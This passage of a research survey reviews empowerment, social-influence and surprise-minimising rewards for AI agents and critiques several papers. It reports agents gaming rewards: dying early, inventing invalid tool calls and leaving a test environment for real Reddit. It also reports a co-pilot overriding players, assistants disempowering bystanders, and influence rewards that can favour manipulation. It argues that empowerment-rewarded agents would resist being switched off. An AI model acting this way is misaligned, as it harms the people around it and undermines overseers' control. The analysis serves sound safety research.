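However, the kind of control the agent sought depended on its sensors. The count included only the agent's final position, so control over the blocks mattered only if it helped the agent move. An agent that also sensed the surrounding blocks would have had a reason to keep some of them, and the flyer might not have destroyed its building material.

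### A longer and wider route

Zhao and colleagues also combined empowerment with a task. A ball had to get from one half of a box to a goal in the other half, and two tunnels led through the wall between them. The tunnel in the middle was shorter but narrow, and the one at the side was wider. The reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}} + \beta \, \mathcal{E}(s)$$

which pays 1 for reaching the goal and adds the current empowerment with weight β. Empowerment was low in the narrow tunnel because the ball kept bumping into the walls, and because a ball in the middle of it could not get out within the five steps that the estimate covered. As β rose, the trained ball came to prefer the wide tunnel, even though it took longer to arrive.

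Zhao and colleagues present this as a safety result. They consider a state intrinsically safe if the agent can reach many different futures from it, because it can then act to prevent bad ones. But the box contained nothing dangerous, and a ball that hit a wall moved back to the nearest free position. The agent took longer on its task to gain control it never needed, which is a clear case of seeking more control than is useful. The same preference might be worth the extra time in a world with real hazards in narrow places, but this experiment doesn't test that. Zhao and colleagues also report the routes only as plotted paths, without success rates or travel times.

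The size of β matters more than it appears to in the plots, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the bonus. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a steady bonus of 0.05 per step is worth about 1 in total, as much as the goal itself. An agent that could earn more than 0.05 per step by waiting in an open part of the box would do best never to reach the goal. The published paths show a longer route rather than endless waiting, so the values of β were presumably too small to make waiting the better choice.

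### Several agents at once

Other agents complicate control because their actions can disturb whatever an agent is trying to influence. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the link between each agent's actions and its own future as a communication channel, with the other agents' actions as noise. They compute how each agent would best use its channel given what the others do, and repeat this until no agent can gain by changing. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment.

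The smallest system was a pair of pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each could apply torque only at its own hinge, and its empowerment was measured only over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it swung upright and stayed there while the tendon held the weaker one down. Pendulums of similar strength could both end upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner.

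A larger experiment simulated 125 birds with a built-in rule to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Under that rule alone, the flock soon flew in one direction, and each bird's influence over its own heading fell steadily. Birds that also steered to maximise empowerment split into two streams flying in opposite directions and kept much more influence over their headings.

Nothing in these worlds gave the agents a use for control, and no agent had a goal concerning the others. The strong pendulum held its partner still as a side effect of gaining firm control over its own angle, and it kept the partner down for as long as it had that control. Gallow suggests that disempowering others could reduce an agent's options, but with the tendon in place, the stronger pendulum had more empowerment when it dominated than when the two shared the upright position. Two linked pendulums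 are too little evidence for a general claim, but they are a counterexample to the idea that an empowerment maximiser always gains from having capable neighbours.

Shah and colleagues also had agents maximise another agent's empowerment. A pendulum that maximised its partner's empowerment helped the partner reach the upright position with less force than it would have needed alone. In a flock of 100 birds, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader flew against the rest, which lined up with one another and gave up much of their own freedom of direction.

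### Measuring control in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses empowerment as a measurement rather than a reward. Language models that act on websites or call software tools are usually graded on hand-written tasks, and Song and colleagues wanted a score that needs no task. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the agent's actual actions and a state some random number of steps later. It leaves out the maximisation in the standard definition of empowerment, so it measures the control an agent uses rather than the control it could have.

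The method turns text into lists of numbers, so that sentences describing the same situation get similar lists. It trains one network to recognise which later observation belongs with the current observation and action, and another to do the same from the current observation alone. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action affected the later observation. In a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where the true values could be calculated directly, the method's ranking of states agreed well with them (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

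Agents with higher scores generally did better on tasks. In a simulated set of websites, the scores' correlation with task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three areas. There was no correlation in the fourth, an online shop where the agent also had to reason about prices. With all four areas pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

As a case study in power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password first. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can. The score therefore picked out the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site, without anyone labelling that moment in advance.

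This doesn't show that the agent sought power, because the tasks required logging in and the instructions gave the address of the page with the login details. Nothing in the experiment rewarded control itself. A test of whether the agent seeks more control than it needs would offer it login details that its task does not require.

High scores could also reflect something other than useful control. In tasks on a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 41% of its attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. Its actions still affected which pages it saw next, so its score rose, but it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models raised their scores by inventing invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. The measure can miss control as well. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there,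 however good the action is, because an action that was certain in advance carries no information. The method therefore relies on giving the agent varied goals so that its actions vary.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

In all these cases, researchers either put empowerment into the reward or only measured it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that an agent like AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans for reward across every computable world, ends up maximising empowerment even though nobody puts it into the reward. Power-seeking would then be part of the agent's own drive, as well as the means to reward that Turner and colleagues describe.

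Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version by Elliot Catt and colleagues that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. It runs as follows:

1. The inverse-model bound equals the mutual information minus a Kullback–Leibler term, as in step 3 of the derivation above. Hayashi and Takahashi call the bound, at its highest over all inverse models, variational empowerment.
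2. They identify the inverse model $q$ with Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions, and the true distribution $p$ with the optimal policy.
3. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy, so the Kullback–Leibler term shrinks to zero.
4. Variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and they conclude that the optimal agent maximises empowerment.

The last step is a problem because it maximizes over $q$ alone, and the mutual information does not depend on $q$. As the Kullback–Leibler term shrinks to zero, the bound rises to the mutual information, which makes the estimate accurate but does not change the agent's control.

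Suppose the only reward in the three-room world lies in the dead end. The optimal agent goes there and stays. Self-AIXI learns to do the same and to predict its own behaviour perfectly, so the Kullback–Leibler term is zero. Its empowerment is also zero, because nothing it does there makes any difference. An agent in the hub with the mediocre inverse model has a Kullback–Leibler term of 1 bit but 2 bits of empowerment. Reaching states with more control requires a change of policy, and shrinking the Kullback–Leibler term does not produce that change.

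Step 2 also has a problem. An inverse model infers the action from the outcome, whereas a policy chooses the action before the outcome occurs. If the optimal policy replaced $p(a \mid s,s')$, then for a single step the two probabilities inside the mutual information would be the same. The mutual information would then be zero in every state, leaving no empowerment to maximise.

Hayashi and Takahashi also give a more familiar reason, that earning reward often requires reaching states with more control. This may well be true, but it is the instrumental argument again. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an agent seeking empowerment would prefer the region with more control. AIXI is not indifferent, however, because it also plans for later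 rewards. It prefers more control exactly when it expects control to lead to more reward, and it chooses differently from the empowerment-seeking agent only where control never does. The ball in the wide tunnel is an empowerment-seeking agent, because Zhao and colleagues added empowerment to its reward.

Power-seeking can be intrinsic, but researchers have shown this only in agents built to seek power for its own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that their work includes no experiments and assumes unlimited computation.

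### Caution and power-seeking

Zhao and colleagues expect empowerment to make agents careful, while Hayashi and Takahashi expect it to make them seek power. The experiments support both. By definition, empowerment falls when an agent loses options or outcomes become more random. The agent can respond by avoiding the cause or controlling it, and it will do whichever leaves it more options. Faced with the same lava, some block-world agents retreated to an island and others dammed the flow.

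Other people also make an agent's surroundings less predictable. Salge and colleagues note that agents that do not coordinate act as noise for one another, and that an agent maximising empowerment tends to avoid noisy places. A weak agent that can move away might therefore leave people alone. The pendulums could not move away from each other, and the stronger one held the weaker one down. The agents' caution in these experiments protected their own options without regard to anyone else's.

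The survey lists a natural aversion to death among the properties of empowerment, and an agent rewarded for empowerment would treat being switched off the same way as touching lava. It would therefore have a reason to avoid whoever holds the switch, or to take the switch away. None of these experiments included an off switch, and their agents looked only a short way ahead, so how strong this reason would be in a capable agent is untested.

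## Agents rewarded for influence over others or for empowering them

The strong pendulum's control over its partner was only a side effect, but designers can reward an agent directly for its effect on others. They can reward it for changing what other agents do, or reward an assistant when the person it helps has more control over the future.

### A bonus for changing what others do

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in simple video games. Each agent collected its own points, and some also earned a bonus for influencing the others. The full reward was $r = \alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the game, $c$ is the influence bonus, and α and β are their weights.

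The bonus depends on what a second agent, j, would have done if the first agent, k, had acted differently. The training code works this out in four steps:

1. It takes the probabilities that j gives to its possible actions, given what k actually did.
2. It replaces k's action with others that k could have taken and recomputes j's probabilities for each.
3. It averages the results, weighting each one by how likely k was to take that action. The average describes how j would behave if it paid no attention to k.
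4. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities from step 1 and this average.

The bonus is the sum over all the other agents:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big( p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\Big\Vert\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j) \Big)$$

Suppose agent k waves half the time and otherwise stands still. Agent j goes left with probability 0.9 if k waves and 0.1 if it doesn't, so j goes left half the time on average. Agent k then earns about 0.53 bits whether it waves or stands still. It would earn nothing if j ignored it or if it always waved, because j's probability of going left given k's action would then equal its average probability.

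Averaged over many steps, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues call it a social form of empowerment. In their first experiment, the code read j's probabilities directly from j's network. In a later one, each agent learned its own model of the others and used it to calculate its bonus.

### Apples, rivers and a locked box

In both of the main games, an agent scores a point for each apple it picks, and selfish play hurts the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with none. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

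The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. The inequity-averse agents come from earlier work by Edward Hughes and colleagues, who penalised an agent when its reward differed too much from those of the rest of the group. Those agents had to see one another's rewards, while the influence agents needed to see only one another's actions.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
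| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence agent beat the agents that had only the game reward. None of the three beat the earlier method in both games, although Jaques and colleagues present them as better than it. The training curves come from the best settings the team found, with five runs each. In Harvest, the team left out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the group does better with one fewer picker.

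In one Cleanup run, a single agent had the influence bonus. It moved only to fetch an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered about as they waited for apples. When it set off, a neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer that one had appeared, and the neighbour changed its planned actions. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees.

Another experiment let each agent send a symbol with no preset meaning at every step. Self-interested agents usually fail to learn to use such a channel. When agents received the influence bonus for their messages, the symbols matched the senders' actions more consistently, and the groups learned faster. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone, without the game reward.

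In a third, smaller environment, one agent was locked in a box and another could either let it out or eat from an endless supply of apples. After its training had settled, the ordinary agent never opened the box. The agent with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps.

### Influence and manipulation

The bonus for opening the box measures only how much the other agent's behaviour changes, not whether that agent is better off. An agent could in principle earn the same bonus by firing the 50-point beam, if the others changed their behaviour to avoid it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in a non-cooperative way, and that cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between α and β.

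They think messages avoid this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and in their design it chooses its actions for game reward only, so it should respond only if responding helps it score. Two results fit this. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence through messages also scored more (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Influence was also rare, rising above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, as expected if listeners were selective.

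This protection depends on listeners who keep learning and meet the same speakers again. Jaques and colleagues note that a liar would lose influence over time in their games, but might not in a single encounter. Even a listener who benefits from a message may do worse than if the speaker had told it everything.

The bonus also depends on the listener's ignorance. The agent in Cleanup had influence because its neighbour couldn't see the apple. If the neighbour had had a better view, it would have had no use for the signal. An agent that planned ahead to gain influence would therefore have a reason to keep others dependent on it. Jaques and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but they didn't design their games to test for it. A reward for influence therefore rewards manipulation when manipulation is the easier way to change behaviour, though in these games sending useful signals seems to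 have been easier.

### Rewarding an assistant for somebody else's control

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed that empowerment could replace the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself. A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to prevent injury and death, since both reduce what the person can do. Maintaining its own empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect itself. In place of obedience, they proposed measuring how much the person's actions influence what the robot later perceives. A robot could calculate all three quantities without understanding a word such as "harm".

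The substitutes are less strict than the laws, however. The robot isn't penalized for causing pain that leaves a person's options intact. A robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would also score as well on influence as one that obeyed, because its actions would carry just as much information about the orders.

Reversing the sign of the reward for another's empowerment also turns a helper into an opponent. As Jaques and colleagues recount, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Julian Togelius designed a video-game enemy that maximised its own empowerment and its influence over the player while minimising the player's empowerment.

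In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant that is rewarded for empowering a person. Their method, assistance via empowerment, estimates the person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the end states vary. The assistant then acts to increase that variation, for example by moving obstacles out of the way. They also tested the method as a co-pilot in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The co-pilot helped players land when the weight on empowerment was modest, but when the weight was too high it overrode them and hovered, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground.

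Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a method that would work in larger environments. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, the control the person actually exercises:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. The sum over time gives the assistant a reason to act now so that the person will have more influence later. The estimate comes from networks trained to match actions with the states that follow them. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In tests, the method did better than earlier ones on a grid with obstacles, and it also worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

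Predictable actions add nothing to this measure, however. If a commuter takes the same train every morning, boarding it adds nothing to their measured control, so the assistant would earn no reward from that choice by keeping the train running.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof averages uniformly over all possible reward functions and assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. This averaging resembles that in Turner and colleagues' POWER, and Thorstad's objection to counting values that an agent doesn't hold applies here too. Myers and colleagues also warn that intrinsic rewards can produce antisocial behaviour when agents work around people. They avoid rewarding the assistant for its own control, but that doesn't determine how it treats people other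 than the one it assists.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They describe the common annoyance of accepting a large block of suggested code and then having to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. They wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

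The training method starts with programs people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model calculates the probability of the text that follows. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product of the probabilities is 0.77 after three words and 0.23 after four, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The reasoning is that predictable keystrokes carry little information about the future, so a programmer who types them exercises little control.

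In a study with 18 programmers, 14 (78%) preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. If programmers had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time. The participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In simulations where a second language model played the programmer on hard coding problems, that model succeeded nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

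These are good results for a more restrained assistant, but they provide little evidence about agents that pursue human empowerment. The assistant learns by imitating shortened passages of human text. It does not estimate how much influence the programmer will have, and its training does not reward it for increasing that influence. Predictable text can also be important. A programmer who is about to depart from the usual choice will still get that choice as a suggestion, and has to notice and reject it.

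### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that serves one person can reduce another person's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms for a manager. It can do this without intending any harm to the rest of the team, because its objective doesn't account for their lost flexibility.

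They count a bystander as disempowered when its effective empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than it would have been with a reference assistant, which in their experiments acted at random. They also prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant picks actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough, unless gains elsewhere make up for the loss. The proof does little more than add up these gains and losses, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

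Their test environment, Disempower-Grid, is a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears somewhere else once they reach it. The assistant earns reward only for helping the user. One version maximised the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and the other worked from the user's likely goal. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted those in which the bystander lost empowerment:

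| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Only the last two rows show a statistically significant difference between the two rewards.

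The bystanders lost control in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed inside it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant never let it out.

The goal-based assistant often froze the bystander when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-based assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

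The 96% is striking, but the other figures are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hurt it, relative to the random one, would disempower it in about half the layouts. By that standard, the empowerment-based assistant was usually no worse for the bystander than the random one, and with the two strongest abilities it was better. In the last row, the random assistant can freeze people and presumably sometimes does, which makes it easier to outperform.

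Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight, on 110 new layouts. The ordinary empowerment-based assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

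### Cannell's case that safe AI need only empower us

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that an AI could serve our long-term interests without learning what they are, by increasing our knowledge, health, wealth and influence. People with very different values all need these. Cannell thinks this approach would mostly avoid the problem of specifying complicated human values, which many people who worry about advanced AI expect to be the main difficulty.

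He sets out the argument as four claims, at least one of which he thinks must be true:

1. Instrumental convergence is false, so capable agents do not tend to seek power.
2. Approximate empowerment is not a useful motive for a highly capable AI.
3. Such an AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. A selfish AI and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell thinks that the first would be good news in itself and that the second and third are implausible, which leaves the fourth. If the fourth is true, the techniques for building a dangerous AI are nearly the same as those for building a helpful one, and developers need to change only whose control the reward measures.

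Cannell concedes that an AI aiming to empower people would first gather knowledge and resources for itself, so its early behaviour would look just like a selfish AI's. Aiming to empower others therefore does not remove the instrumental pursuit of power. He suggests testing such systems in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings, because their words and actions would not reveal whether they were selfish.

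### Spending power, and the right horizon

Readers of the essay objected that people want power partly in order to use it. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also earn more reward by persuading him to care only about accumulation. Harris's paperclip maker would eventually use up its POWER, but an assistant rewarded for how much control a person has would have no reason to let that person use up theirs.

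Cannell replied that the hovering co-pilot's game is too short to be a fair test. In a longer game, with limited fuel and a life to continue after the mission, he argued, landing would leave the pilot the most options. He may be right about the lander, but another commenter pointed to people who give up options on purpose, such as tourists who take a submarine into the deep ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell regards most such choices as exchanges of one kind of power for another. The tourist, for example, turns money into a story that impresses friends. Almost any choice can be redescribed in this way, which makes his claim difficult to test.

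Cannell concedes that some pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, reduce a person's long-term control. He proposes that the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment for the long term. This weakens his claim, since learning human values was the task he wanted to avoid, and it requires deciding where the short term ends. He describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant that planned only a few steps ahead blocked a companion from entering a tunnel with few options inside, although a large reward lay at the far end. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way, but too long a horizon brings back the hoarding.

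### Control without values

Another objection concerns the formula itself. One commenter imagined an AI that forces a person to sit at a box that scrambles every keypress and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the keyboard has 32 keys, a hundred presses carry 500 bits, and each sequence leads to a different future. The person's empowerment would be enormous, yet they would have no idea which keys lead to a future they want. Effective empowerment does not rule out this case, because it too measures only how strongly actions and outcomes are connected. To rule it out, an AI would have to model what the person understands.

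Another long reply questioned whether the concept is clear enough for an AI to extend to unfamiliar situations, giving the example that it is unclear how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. The reply also compared an AI that earns money on Monday and gives it to a person on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry. Both leave the person with more power from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that a highly capable AI could earn the money itself more easily than it could remake a person to earn it. That is a reason to expect the first plan, but it leaves the second permissible whenever it is easier.

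The sharpest disagreement was about a person who, after a very long life, calmly decides to end it. Cannell thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent the suicide, because most versions of that person would want to live. The commenter who raised the case replied that someone who must overpower or negotiate with the AI to get what they validly want has already lost what was supposed to make the AI safe. The same objection would apply to smaller decisions that reduce a person's power.

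Cannell also leaves open whose empowerment should count, and suggests that it might include that of all humanity, animals or even more abstract agents. Adding up everyone's empowerment requires deciding how much weight each person gets, a problem Yang and colleagues faced with only two people. People also use power against one another. An AI that gave everyone in a city the means to build a bomb would increase each person's options, but only until someone used one.

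## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Surprise minimisation, the opposite of a curiosity bonus, rewards an agent for staying in situations it already expects. The idea comes from biology. An animal survives only while its temperature, food supply and other conditions stay within narrow limits, and its surroundings constantly disrupt them. People build houses and pipe in water to keep these conditions steady. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) asked whether a reward for keeping order could teach an artificial agent useful behaviour without any task reward.

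### How SMiRL works

The name is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Each episode starts with an empty record, and three steps then repeat:

1. The agent acts and reaches a state $s_t$.
2. The training code checks how probable that state was under a density model $p_\theta$, fitted to the states visited earlier in the episode, and pays the agent $r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$.
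3. The code adds the new state to the record and refits the model.

For the video game Tetris, the model is simple. It keeps one number $\theta_i$ for each square of the board, the share of the time that a block has occupied it. With $s_i = 1$ for a full square and 0 for an empty one, the reward is

$$r = \sum_i \big[ s_i \log \theta_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-\theta_i) \big]$$

If a square has been full 10% of the time, the agent's penalty is 0.15 bits for finding it empty and 3.3 bits for finding it full. The agent does best on a board that always looks much the same.

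The same board can therefore earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, depending on what came before. A policy that saw only the board could not tell the two cases apart, so the reward would seem to change for no reason, which standard learning algorithms assume does not happen. SMiRL solves this by adding the model's parameters θ and the number of steps so far to the state, so that the policy is $\pi(a \mid s, \theta, t)$. The step count matters because a new observation can shift an average much more at step 5 than at step 500.

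With this larger state, the agent can also plan for changes in its own model. Berseth and colleagues imagine a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but once it is inside, the model soon assigns high probability to what the robot observes there. Unlike most policies trained on a novelty bonus, this one also receives the record of what is familiar as input.

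### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces of three squares. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent whose reward was a penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board close to empty, which is the easiest pattern to keep repeating. The inverse-model curiosity and random network distillation agents built increasingly varied heaps, and their scores fell as training went on.

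In the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. SMiRL was also tested on a simulated walking robot, with 12 training runs per method. When the robot was sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a pedestal, with boxes flying at it, it learned to keep its balance. Robots rewarded for seeking novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many different ways to fall.

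In the harder maze task, enemies pursued the agent through a house whose doors moved between episodes, and only a room at the far side was safe. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. Adding a count bonus, a form of curiosity reward, to SMiRL's reward for avoiding surprise led the agent to search for the doors and find the room. The agent accepted more surprise early in the episode in exchange for much less later.

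### Why control needs a disruptive world

Berseth and colleagues think these skills appear because the worlds are unstable, meaning they become disorderly unless the agent intervenes. To measure this instability, they compared the entropy of the states reached by a SMiRL agent, a novelty-seeking agent using random network distillation, and an agent that acted at random.

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random |
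|---|---|---|
| Doom, defend the line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, take cover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |

In the first three games, seeking novelty added almost nothing to the disorder that random play already produced, while reducing that disorder took skill. In Berzerk, there was little disorder to remove. However, the measure comes from trained agents, so it is better for describing where SMiRL succeeded than for predicting where it will succeed. In River Raid, the agent ended up with more entropy than random play, so it failed at its own objective.

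Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested a surprise-minimising agent in different environments. In a maze where nothing moved, it learned to stand still. In a field of randomly flying butterflies, it learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer flies about. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored zero.

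### Dying to avoid surprise

Berseth and colleagues had to stop their surprise-minimising agents from ending episodes early, even though surprise minimisation seems close to self-preservation. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible because each death returned them to a familiar starting state, so the team made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents quickly stacked pieces into one tower, which loses the game before the board has had time to vary. The team then reset the board after each loss but let the episode and its record continue.

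The reward in the Tetris formula is never above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total, the reverse of a curiosity bonus. This gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. With continuous measurements, such as a robot's joint angles, the model produces probability densities, whose logarithm can be positive. The incentive to prolong an episode then depends partly on the arbitrary choice of measurement units.

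### The dark-room objection

If a creature wants to avoid surprise, why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there? This objection is older than SMiRL and was raised against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their long-run surprise low. In active inference, the associated theory of behaviour, an organism chooses the actions it expects to reduce its surprise. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone restated the problem in 2020.

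Defenders of active inference reply that surprise depends on an animal's model, and that evolution has given animals models in which being warm and fed is likely. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. In a dark room it is always hungry, and its surprise is always 3.3 bits. If foraging succeeds half the time, the animal's surprise averages 1.7 bits, so it leaves the room to forage.

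They also point out that the quantity an active-inference agent minimises when it plans, the expected free energy, gives credit for information:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid o)\,\Vert\, q(z)\big)\big]$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability the model assigns to the observation $o$, and the last term is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state $z$ of the world. The agent learns nothing by staying in the dark, so it has a reason to look for the light switch, at least until it knows what is in the room.

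These replies may save the theory as an account of animals, but the one about expectations works by putting the animal's goals into its model. Berseth and colleagues note that many active-inference methods encode the task reward as a fixed prior over states. A prior that the agent will be fed is more or less a reward for food. SMiRL has no such prior. Its model is based only on the current episode, so after enough time in a dark room, darkness is no longer surprising. When the team added a prior by hand, filling the record with a checkerboard pattern before a game of Tetris began, the agent tried to build checkerboards out of the pieces.

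### Certainty about what is out of sight

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) reward an agent for making the hidden states of its environment predictable, rather than just its observations. A SMiRL agent that sees only a camera image can succeed by looking at a wall. Friston argues that low entropy in an organism's sensations also limits the entropy of the hidden states behind them. Rhinehart and colleagues object that his proof assumes a smooth one-to-one match between states and observations, which fails for anything out of view.

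Their agent instead keeps beliefs about the whole hidden state, including objects it can't currently see. In their example, an agent chops down a tree while a goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes less certain where the goat is. To make its beliefs both precise and stable, it has to find the goat and then build a fence around it.

A neural network turns the images and actions so far into a belief $q_t(z)$, and the training code averages the beliefs of the episode into $\bar q(z)$. Their aim is to make the entropy of this average small. They tried several rewards:

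- **Certainty**, $-H(q_t)$, pays for a sharp belief now.
- **Information gain** pays for what each observation teaches the agent about the hidden state.
- **Niche creation**, $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar q]$, is SMiRL applied to beliefs instead of images.
- **IC2**, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \Vert \bar q)$, is their main method, and pays for a belief that stays close to the average.

Consider a single particle that jumps at random among 16 squares until the agent touches it, which stops it for good. The agent can hide in another room, watch the particle, or stop it. Once it has settled into one of these habits, its reward per step, in bits, is:

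| Reward | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on the camera image | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Certainty | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes stopping the particle better than both alternatives. An agent with the IC2 reward could also hide, because a belief that stays equally vague never differs from its average. Rhinehart and colleagues added the extra term to encourage exploration, and their trained IC2 agents did not hide, presumably because learned beliefs drift more than the beliefs in this simplified example.

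The agent also has to know that moving particles exist. If it never met one, its beliefs would contain none, and hiding would look safe. A separate exploration policy therefore seeks out places where the predictions of seven versions of the prediction model differ, and its experience trains the model of the world.

### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

They tested the agents in three worlds, with three training runs per method and 50 episodes from each run:

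- Two rooms, one empty and one with up to five moving particles. The agent saw only a small area around itself.
- A circular Doom arena, where the agent stood in the middle and could turn and shoot at approaching monsters.
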